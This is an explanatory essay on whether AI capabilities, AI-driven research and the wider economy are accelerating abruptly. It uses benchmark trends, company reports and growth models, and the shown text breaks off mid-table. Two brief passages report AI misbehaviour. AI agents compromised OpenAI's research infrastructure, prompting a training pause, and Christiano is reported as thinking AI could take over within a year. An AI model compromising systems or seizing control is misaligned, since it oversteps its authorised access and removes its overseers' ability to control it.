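The number of disclosures depends on effort as well as ability. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to partner organisations so they could find and fix flaws before its public release, and this probably came with a large increase in spending. *AI Radar #31* quotes an Epoch analysis that tries to separate effort from ability. Epoch found that the model was about seven months ahead of past trends at writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). It was less sure how much better the model was at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

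Seven months is a substantial lead in a field where defenders have to fix each flaw before an attacker uses it, but it is a small fraction of a moderate discontinuity.

### The Remote Labor Index

Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose in a more dramatic-looking step. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, and 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, from that November.

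In percentage points, this looks like a sharp acceleration. The score rose by 18.5 points in the first eleven months and by about 20 in the next two, a gain that would have taken about a year at the earlier rate.

But percentages can make steady progress look sudden, as in the chess example. A fairer comparison uses log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of success. If p is the share of projects completed successfully, then

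log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

On this scale, each tenfold rise in the odds counts as the same amount of progress.

| Date | Score | Odds of success | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 1 to 39 | −3.66 |
| September 2026 | about 21% | 1 to 3.8 | −1.32 |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | 1 to 1.4 | −0.35 |

The log-odds rose by 2.34 in the first eleven months, or about 0.21 a month. They then rose by 0.97 in two months, an increase that would have taken about four and a half months at the earlier rate. That put them about two and a half months ahead of the trend. Even if the whole increase had happened overnight, it would have put them less than five months ahead.

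This trend has only two points, and the first is uncertain. The index contains 240 projects, so a score of 2.5% means about six successes. If the best agent had by chance succeeded on twelve, the last step would equal about six and a half months of progress, and if it had succeeded on only three, about three and a half.

Anthropic also ran Claude Fable 5.2 at a different setting, high effort, which lets a model do more computation on each project. Fable and Opus are separate lines of models, so the last step may partly reflect a difference between them that already existed in September. The index shows very fast progress over thirteen months but little evidence of a jump at the end.

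### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

The mathematical results look more like a jump. According to a 2026 report by Retraction Watch, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. Later that month, its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) describes the proof, which also settled the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Human mathematicians had settled it in three dimensions only the year before.

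On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

The ages of these problems don't measure how much progress the results represent, because a problem's age depends only on when someone first posed it. The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859, so by this measure its proof would count as 167 years of progress, almost five times as much as a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, even if the two proofs had been equally difficult to find. A jump can be converted into years of earlier progress only if the quantity was already rising at a known rate, which doesn't apply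 to a theorem because it is either proved or not.

AI's mathematical ability had been rising quickly before October. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, scored 43% on RiemannBench, a test of research-level mathematics, and that Mythos 5, released in June, scored 55%. The odds of success had risen about 1.6-fold in two months, close to the earlier pace on the Remote Labor Index. Later in the year, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, another advanced test. A test can't show much progress beyond that score, so some of the best measures stopped being useful for tracking progress at about the time AI began to solve the open problems.

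Testing older models on OpenAI's list of problems could provide a better measure. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) says that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and that the model made progress on about 9% of them. If a model from a year earlier made progress on 1%, the odds of progress would have risen about tenfold, roughly what the Remote Labor Index showed in eleven months. If the older model made progress on only one problem, the odds would have risen about 400-fold. That rise would take a little over two years at the Remote Labor Index's pace, so even this extreme case would put mathematics less than a year and a half ahead of that pace, although the index measures a different kind of work.

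The timing of the announcements also made progress look more sudden. OpenAI worked through thousands of problems with a model the public could not use, then posted the results on a single day. If it had published each result as it came, people would have seen a rapid stream of proofs. Human help and spending matter too. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until, as he put it, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", so the proof was not a test of the model working alone.

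Forecasters had expected all this much later. In late 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also asked researchers when AI would be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 27 years, or by about 2050. AI helped to prove one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, three years after the survey.

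A result can arrive 24 years ahead of a forecast without being ahead of the trend, because the forecasters may have misjudged how fast AI was already improving at mathematics. Their record suggests that they did. In the same series of surveys, the date by which researchers gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at about 8%, while Yudkowsky had said at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which surprised both Christiano and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had given this outcome about twice the probability that Christiano had, so it is only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

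The best evidence for Christiano's side is that no company was far ahead of the others. In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in computer science that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes a separate refutation. An internal Claude model had found the main idea for it ten days before OpenAI published. If one project had made a sudden leap, its closest competitor would probably not have reached the same result in the same month.

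The refutation also fits Yudkowsky's view that smooth progress can have abrupt effects. Computer scientists had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard, and the refutation immediately removed the support for those arguments. A slightly weaker model that nearly refuted the hypothesis would not have affected any of them.

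## Is AI already speeding up its own development enough?

Benchmarks and proofs show how capable AI has become, but not how much AI contributed to that progress. AI companies have begun to publish figures about their own research, and economists have used them to estimate whether the self-improvement loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating without more chips or staff. The main estimates put it somewhat below or right at that threshold, and changing a single uncertain input can reverse the conclusion.

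### What the companies report

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, compared with 1% five months earlier. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, includes these figures in its warning, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026). According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), Anthropic's staff divided their work on new models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the time people spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

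A rise from 1% to 26% multiplies the odds about 35-fold in five months, while the odds of success on the Remote Labor Index took eleven months to rise tenfold. But a rating scale can exaggerate how fast something changes. A task that needs a little less help each month isn't counted until its rating reaches "high-level supervision", and many similar tasks may reach that rating at the same time.

The effect on research is also smaller than the figure suggests. If 26% of the work took people no time, the same staff could do about 35% more in total, since 1 / 0.74 is about 1.35. AI also helps with the other 74%, but the figure doesn't measure how much.

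Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which is equivalent to doubling about every 27 days. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the median member of the company's research staff was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. Until June, AI agents had worked fewer hours in total than the researchers. By August, they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

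OpenAI believes it now has an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still choose what to work on and which results to pursue, and very little of the agents' work is high-level planning. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successes.

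Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives more evidence of the same kind. It reports that AI systems could reproduce the results in a set of research papers about 20% of the time in 2024, and that fifteen months later they had nearly reached the maximum score on that test. Cunningham and colleagues cite two more figures from it. Anthropic's engineers were adding about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared research decisions made by Claude Mythos Preview with those of its human researchers, the model's decisions were better 64% of the time, up from 50% for the models of 2025.

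### How far to trust the reports

People can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker et al., 2025) describes a trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. They worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

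AI has improved so much since then that the 19% figure is a poor guide to the effect of today's tools. The gap between the programmers' estimates and their measured times still matters, though, because most later figures are self-reported. Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. In a larger survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that they produced 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI, depending on how the question was asked.

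The two surveys may differ partly because they measured different things. If an engineer uses AI to make a chart in ten minutes instead of forty, the engineer is four times as fast at making charts. But if nobody would have bothered with that chart before, it may add very little value. A reader of the blog run by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, objects similarly to any measure of how much work AI does or speeds up, because having AI changes what work a company chooses to do.

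Companies also rely on their staff's opinions when they conclude that AI is not yet dangerous. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace the company's entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to settle the question. So there is no reason to assume that self-reports always err in the same direction.

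Counts of code, computing and agent hours don't depend on anyone's impressions, but they measure activity rather than progress. OpenAI makes this point about its own figures. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, but they also had far more computing power. The companies' reports are therefore good evidence that AI's role in research is growing quickly, but they don't reliably show how much faster the research is going.

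### Cunningham and colleagues: 9% against 15%

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index must add to research productivity for the acceleration to sustain itself. They multiply three numbers, and the product must be more than one:

returns to research × research gain per point × points gained per unit of efficiency > 1

The first number is about 1. Algorithms have become roughly three times as efficient each year, while the staff and computing power that go into research have also roughly tripled, so doubling the research effort has doubled efficiency. The third number is about 6.5. In past models, each 2.7-fold rise in effective compute has added 6.5 points to the index, so each doubling has added about 4.5. (The factor of 2.7 is the base of natural logarithms, which keeps the arithmetic simple.) This gives the threshold for the gain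 per point, g:

1 × g × 6.5 > 1, so g > 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15

Raising the index by one point requires algorithms about 15% more efficient, which requires about 15% more research. If one point of progress makes research 15% more productive, that gain is enough to reach the next point. If the gain is smaller, people have to make up the difference with more chips or staff.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of this period, and use the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for the end of it:

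ln(4) / 16 = 1.39 / 16, or about 0.09

That is 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold. To average 15% over those 16 points, AI would have had to make research nearly 12 times as productive.

Cunningham and colleagues call this calculation very rough, and it is easy to see how the answer could change:

| Assumption | Gain per point | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 9% | 15% |
| AI makes staff 1.4 to 2 times as productive, as in METR's survey | 2% to 4% | 15% |
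| Staff account for only a third of research inputs | 3% | 15% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 17% | 15% |
| Algorithms become 10 times as efficient each year | 9% | 7% |

The second and third rows make an explosion look further away. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also point out that making people faster doesn't speed up research by the same amount, because research also needs computing power. One estimate they cite puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model.

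The fourth row matters more for what happens next, because the 9% is an average over more than a year, while the loop depends on how much the latest point of progress adds. The AI of early 2025, which could barely help with research, probably added much less per point than AI that can do a quarter of the work with only high-level supervision. Cunningham and colleagues also believe the gain per point is rising, noting that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

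The last row uses another published estimate of algorithmic progress, which Cunningham and colleagues list but don't use. That estimate more than doubles the returns to research and halves the threshold. But OpenAI's sudden increase in the computing it uses for internal coding suggests that research inputs are now growing faster than threefold a year, which would lower the returns again.

Even if the loop passed the threshold, it might stay above it only for a while. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of its own development it is best at until there is little left to improve. For example, if a program uses half of a chip's capacity, perfecting it can at most double its speed. Many of AI's contributions so far are valuable but limited in this way. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with autonomously making several improvements to how efficiently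 its models run, as part of work that included better caching and faster low-level code.

### Tadepalli: why two things must improve

Tadepalli doubts that one number can describe AI's contribution to research. In the standard model, enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. That implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

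Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, all of which need doing, and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much AI can get done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. An AI that does the same task better counts as more efficient, because he treats higher quality within a task as equivalent to using less computing power.

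Neither kind of progress is enough alone. Suppose AI could do half of all research tasks and became so efficient that its work on them was effectively unlimited. People would move to the other half, which would then limit overall progress. Under Tadepalli's main assumption about how well extra work on one task can make up for less work on another, research output could rise at most about sixfold.

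Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run AI that does the work of another 1,000. If the AI learned to do every task but became no more efficient, the company would still have the equivalent of only 2,000 researchers. Greater capability would let the AI work on more kinds of tasks, but it wouldn't increase the total amount of AI labor.

The returns to efficiency and the returns to capability must therefore both exceed one. The returns to efficiency are the number of times AI's efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. The returns to capability measure how fast the limit set by tasks only humans can do rises over the same period. Progress eventually follows the slower of the two, so growth slows down if either is below one.

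For efficiency, Tadepalli divides its yearly growth by the growth in research staff, both as natural logarithms:

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Each year, AI became about 2.5 times as efficient while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. At those rates, each doubling of research effort makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to double research effort again.

Estimating the returns to capability takes more steps, because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to better software. He then uses how long METR's tasks take people to estimate that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He estimates the returns to capability at 3.45, well above one.

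He then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from its plausible range:

| Kind of progress | Best estimate of returns | 95% interval | Simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both together | – | – | 49% |

A software intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the result depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency is the weaker link, as it was in 80% of the simulations.

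The evidence on efficiency is very uncertain. The returns to efficiency would be about 1.4 based on one of his sources, which tracks the price of answering difficult science questions with AI, but about 0.1 based on another, which counts only improvements that work equally well for models of every size. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the slowest fifth.

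An explosion in this sense might also be hard to notice. With returns of 1.07, and λ (the discount for duplicated work) at 0.6, each doubling of efficiency would take about 97% as long as the one before. After a thousandfold gain, a doubling would still take about three-quarters as long as it did at the start. With returns of 2.52, at the top of the interval, each doubling would take 78% as long as the one before, and after a thousandfold gain a doubling would take less than a tenth as long as it did at the start. Much of Tadepalli's 49% therefore covers explosions far more gradual than the abrupt change that most people associate with a singularity.

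Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough now, when people still do most of the research, while Tadepalli asks whether it would become strong enough if recent trends continued and the human share kept shrinking. The two don't really contradict each other, because the loop could easily be too weak today and strong enough in a few years.

### Other estimates of the returns

Several researchers have estimated the returns to software research without separating capability from efficiency. Eth and Davidson compared how fast software improved in several fields with how fast research inputs grew, while Davidson and Houlden used data from computer vision. Tadepalli also cites Erdil and colleagues (2024), who studied chess programs, and Ho and Whitfill (2025), who studied language models and computer vision.

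| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | – | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

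Most of the central values are slightly above one, but most of the ranges extend below it. The agreement among the studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share some of their data and all compare uncertain growth rates. The highest central value is for language models, the most relevant field here, but it rests on a single estimate.

Eth and Davidson's range is more favourable to an explosion than Davidson and Houlden's, which allows for returns as low as 0.4. Both pairs assume that AI has already taken over all the research, so their figures don't show whether AI is accelerating now. On that assumption, Davidson and Houlden guessed that a software intelligence explosion had about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten.

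### Would a shortage of computing power stop it?

Researchers need computing power to test ideas as well as to run AI assistants. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training of its models, and the rest to experiments. If AI produces a hundred times as many ideas but the company can test no more than before, much of the extra work may be wasted.

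The outcome depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If L is research labour and E is the computing power for experiments, a common formula for research output is:

R = (½ L^ρ + ½ E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Suppose L and E both start at 1 and AI multiplies L by 100. If σ is 2, so that clever design can often make up for missing experiments, research output rises about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, output doesn't quite double, and even unlimited labour would only double it.

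In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out whether labour can replace computing power in AI research. They used data on staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model suggests that it can do so fairly easily. But when they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, they found that labour can hardly replace computing power. With data from only four companies, they could not tell which model was right.

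Tadepalli's model leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which he admits is one of the biggest potential obstacles to an explosion. His 49% should therefore probably be lower. But the model also leaves out the possibility that AI will become much better than any human at choosing which experiments are worth running, which would save computing power and raise the figure again.

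Computing power is also a bottleneck in training. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a roughly 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Improvements that help more as models get larger contributed a factor of about 2,700, while those that work equally well at any size contributed a factor of only about 2.6.

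This could be a serious problem for an explosion driven by software alone. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with an extreme case, in which capability is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T. A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. If T is 100, improving A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but improving A to 1,000 adds nothing more unless computing power also increases.

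However, researchers may have found so many improvements for large models because they knew their computing power was about to grow. If it stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for improvements that work at a fixed size. The historical data can't show how many of those exist, because companies have never had to rely on them.

Safety rules can also slow research. In July 2026, after AI agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August it restricted its Astra model to more secure systems because of the model's hacking ability. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers made up about 85% of the drop by working on other models. A company can evidently work around a limit on one model much more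 easily than a limit on all of them.

### The warning and the sceptics

Chan and colleagues issued GovAI's warning on 28 September 2026. The group includes the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic, according to *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026). They argue that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, but once AI matches expert researchers, a single company might be able to run the equivalent of millions of them.

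Chan and colleagues accept that limited computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns and long training runs could each prevent an intelligence explosion. They still argue for acting now, because an explosion would leave governments very little time to respond. They want companies to report how much of their research AI is doing before anyone knows whether one is coming.

A day earlier, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) had made the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* Smith (2026), the economics blogger who published the essay, sums up Naam's view in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* as that an explosion is not imminent. Smith has come to doubt that people worried about AI safety should be arguing about an explosion at all.

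The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains why Anthropic's figures need not mean that an explosion is near. He distinguishes between handing a task to AI, automating the task, automating a whole process, making faster progress, and starting a self-reinforcing loop, which readers of such figures tend to confuse. Each can happen without the next. He notes that many software companies now have AI write nearly all of their code, but they release products only moderately faster, and it's unclear whether their customers are any better off.

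Narayanan also worries that researchers who all use similar AI models will end up with similar ideas, so each could become more productive while the field as a whole slows down. He expects people to remain a bottleneck because AI will take over anything they can specify as a task, but they will keep the essential, hard-to-describe work between tasks. On Anthropic's scale, the highest level of automation was still at 0%.

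People remain a bottleneck at every stage of Tadepalli's model, as in Narayanan's argument, but an explosion can still happen if their share of the work keeps shrinking quickly enough. Narayanan would be right if the share stopped shrinking at, say, 10% because the remaining work could not be turned into tasks. Nobody has shown that it would stop, but METR's time horizon can't rule this out, because it is measured entirely on well-defined tasks.

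The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes some of these objections seriously but still expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the acceleration Patel describes. Patel says he has argued for a year and a half that AI is less productive than its test scores suggest because it learns poorly on the job. He thinks it is naive to assume that a system like GPT-6 can take over all office work.

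The Epoch index did not visibly speed up over the summer of 2026, while the share of Anthropic's research that AI did with only high-level supervision was rising from 1% to 26%. Sceptics can also cite this, but the index probably couldn't have shown the effect. If AI made researchers four times as productive, and researchers account for a third of research inputs, research would go about 1.6 times as fast. Better algorithms have provided a little over 40% of the recent growth in effective compute, and more computing power the rest, so overall progress would speed up by about a quarter, from 14 points a year to between 17 and 18. Over six months that would add less than two points, while the uncertainty in a single model's score spans seven. Companies also developed the models they released that summer mostly with earlier, less capable AI.

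### What forecasters expect

Forecasters have become much bolder in predicting an acceleration. In August 2025, METR asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) whether the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, tripling the growth rate would mean growth of about a thousandfold a year.

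In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. His forecast is about whether AI can do the work without people, which is a separate question from METR's about how much AI speeds up progress. A company might automate all of its research and see only a modest acceleration because computing power held it back, or it might triple its rate of progress while people still made the main decisions.

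*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a METR report in November then led many people to reconsider their forecasts, including Christiano, long the best-known defender of gradual progress. He now expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and wants companies to pause until alignment and security are much better. These views are consistent with his belief that progress will be continuous.

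## Would a jump in AI become a jump in technology and the economy?

Even if AI improved as suddenly as Christiano now expects, other technology and the economy might not. Some technologies would change almost as fast as the AI, while others would have to wait for people to test, build and approve them. Growth in the whole economy is much harder to predict. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) ran one model with two sets of assumptions. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 under the first set, while incomes become infinite around 2060 under the second.

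### From better AI to better technology

A new technology usually has to go through research, testing, and then production. AI that could do a researcher's job would directly speed up only the first stage. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore discuss a "technology explosion", a burst of new inventions, separately from an "industrial explosion", a burst of production.

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of its research tasks that AI performs, how productive AI is at those tasks, and how severe the bottlenecks are. Suppose a new battery takes ten years to develop, with nine years of reading, design and analysis and one year of tests. If AI did the nine years of thinking instantly, the project would take one year, which is ten times faster. A more intelligent AI could speed it up further only by shortening the tests. To make the project a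 hundred times faster, it would have to cut them to about five weeks.

The speedup would be very different in other fields. If tests took six of the ten years, as they might for a drug, the project would go only 1.7 times as fast even if the thinking took no time. If tests took five weeks, as they might for software, it would go about a hundred times as fast.

A tenfold speed-up is the "century in a decade" that MacAskill and Moorhouse predict, even though people often use this arithmetic to argue against an explosion. AI could also get more out of each test. If one drug in ten succeeds in trials today and AI raised that to half by choosing better drugs, the same number of trials would produce five times as many medicines, though none would arrive sooner.

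### Workers that factories can make

The case for very fast growth starts from the fact that labor limits growth now, since a country can double its machines but not its workers on demand. In a standard formula where machines account for a third of output, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only 26%. The cost of replacing worn-out machines doubles too, so adding machines soon stops being worthwhile, and growth comes to depend on new ideas.

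If AI and robots could do all the work, factories could build their own workforce. Doubling the number of machines would then double output, which could pay for the next doubling. Jones and Tonetti cite several writers, including Tom Davidson (2021) and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023), who argue that explosive growth could follow once AI automates the production of both goods and ideas. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the economic models and finds that automating the production of goods would be enough on its own to change growth dramatically, because machines could then replicate themselves.

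In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) tries to estimate how fast such an economy could grow. He uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and data on the equipment and buildings each industry owns. The mathematician John von Neumann had shown how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy that makes all its own inputs can grow.

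The simplest case has only one product, a machine that builds machines. If each machine builds one copy a year and a tenth of the machines wear out, the number grows by 90% a year and doubles in about 13 months. In a real economy, steel mills need electricity, power stations need steel, and both need robots, so the industries have to grow together in the right proportions.

Binder finds that a fully automated economy using the methods of 2017 could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years if he allows for construction delays. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive would hardly change this, because they are a small part of total output. Growth would be this fast mainly because people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, while an automated economy could reinvest nearly everything. If it reinvested half, output would double every 20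 months.

Robots would also be a good investment for their owners. A $30,000 robot that replaced a worker costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of working round the clock.

This requires AI that can do all the work people do, including physical work, but not superintelligence or any new invention. Binder says today's systems are not close to doing all that work. He also expects a slow start because few of the necessary robots exist and the tools for making them are scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. At first, the prices of physical goods would rise as investors competed for machinery and builders, and factories might hire more people.

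### How fast could robots multiply?

Denain and Rivière (2026) studied this early phase in more detail in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* The world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend, because most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 precision gearboxes, called reducers, and the world's entire supply would be enough for only about 500,000 robots a year. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and usually at least two years in the West.

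Denain and Rivière then imagined that robots became useful enough for demand to surge at the end of 2027. They compared this with the Second World War, when annual growth in American fighter production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. They think companies could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 and might plausibly make 5 to 10 million, but that more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Binder expects tens of millions of robots within a few years, though he counts robots of every kind.

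Ten million humanoids, each doing the work of four people by never stopping, would add only about 1% to the world's workforce of roughly 3.6 billion. But if production then doubled every year, it would reach a billion robots a year in under seven years. Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots building robots, so their limits apply to the start of an industrial explosion and are of little use for predicting its later speed.

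Others think it could eventually go much faster. Davidson and Rose Hadshar wrote about the industrial explosion in 2025. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss three phases of this explosion. First AI directs human workers, then robots and factories replicate without people, and finally machines build products atom by atom, much as Drexler imagined. They also discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week.

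The energy supply would soon limit such an economy's growth. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimated that solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold, which is fewer than 12 doublings. If energy use grew with output, an economy that doubled every week would reach that limit in less than three months, and one that doubled every year would take nearly 12 years. Binder's yearly doubling has much better support than the weekly one because he derives it from production methods that already exist.

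### Loops that are too weak alone

Growth could also accelerate even if no single feedback loop is strong enough to cause it alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field helps research in others.

Suppose that a 1% improvement in either software or chips raises the rate of improvement in that field by 0.7% and in the other field by 0.4%. If only software improves, its progress fades, because 0.7% is less than 1%. If both improve by 1%, the rate of improvement in each rises by 0.7% + 0.4%, or 1.1%, and progress accelerates. If the effect of each field on the other were only 0.2%, the total would be 0.9%, and progress would fade even with both improving.

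A second feedback loop is economic. Better AI raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more research and chips, which improve AI further. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. When they assumed full automation of software research but only 5% automation of work in other sectors, simulated growth became infinite within six years.

That result is striking given so little automation outside software, but it comes only from a simulation. The paper finds that bottlenecks don't change the conclusion if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Economists who emphasise bottlenecks doubt that AI will take over tasks that quickly.

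Cunningham and colleagues expect loops through the wider economy to be slower than those inside AI research. They point out that a smaller loop already exists, since a company with a better model earns more and can buy more chips. But investors fund most of this spending based on their expectations, so the loop could weaken if they lost confidence.

### Weak links

Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) gives the best-known reason for expecting slower growth. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. They still have to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can invert it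 almost instantly.

Jones calls such steps weak links. The standard example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was destroyed in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in cold weather. The other parts could not make up for the failed seal, however good they were.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in 2017. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* draws on their work to explain why automating most tasks has a very different effect from automating all of them. As televisions and food become cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on services like health care and education, which are hard to make more efficient. Slow progress in those services then matters more to the whole economy. Aghion and his co-authors thought the same could happen in research, although they accepted that growth might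 explode if AI completely automated the production of both goods and ideas.

As with computing power in AI research, the size of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose AI makes a share s of the economy's inputs free and unlimited, while the rest stay as they are. If σ is below one, output is multiplied by:

(1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1))

| Share of inputs that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
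|---|---|---|---|
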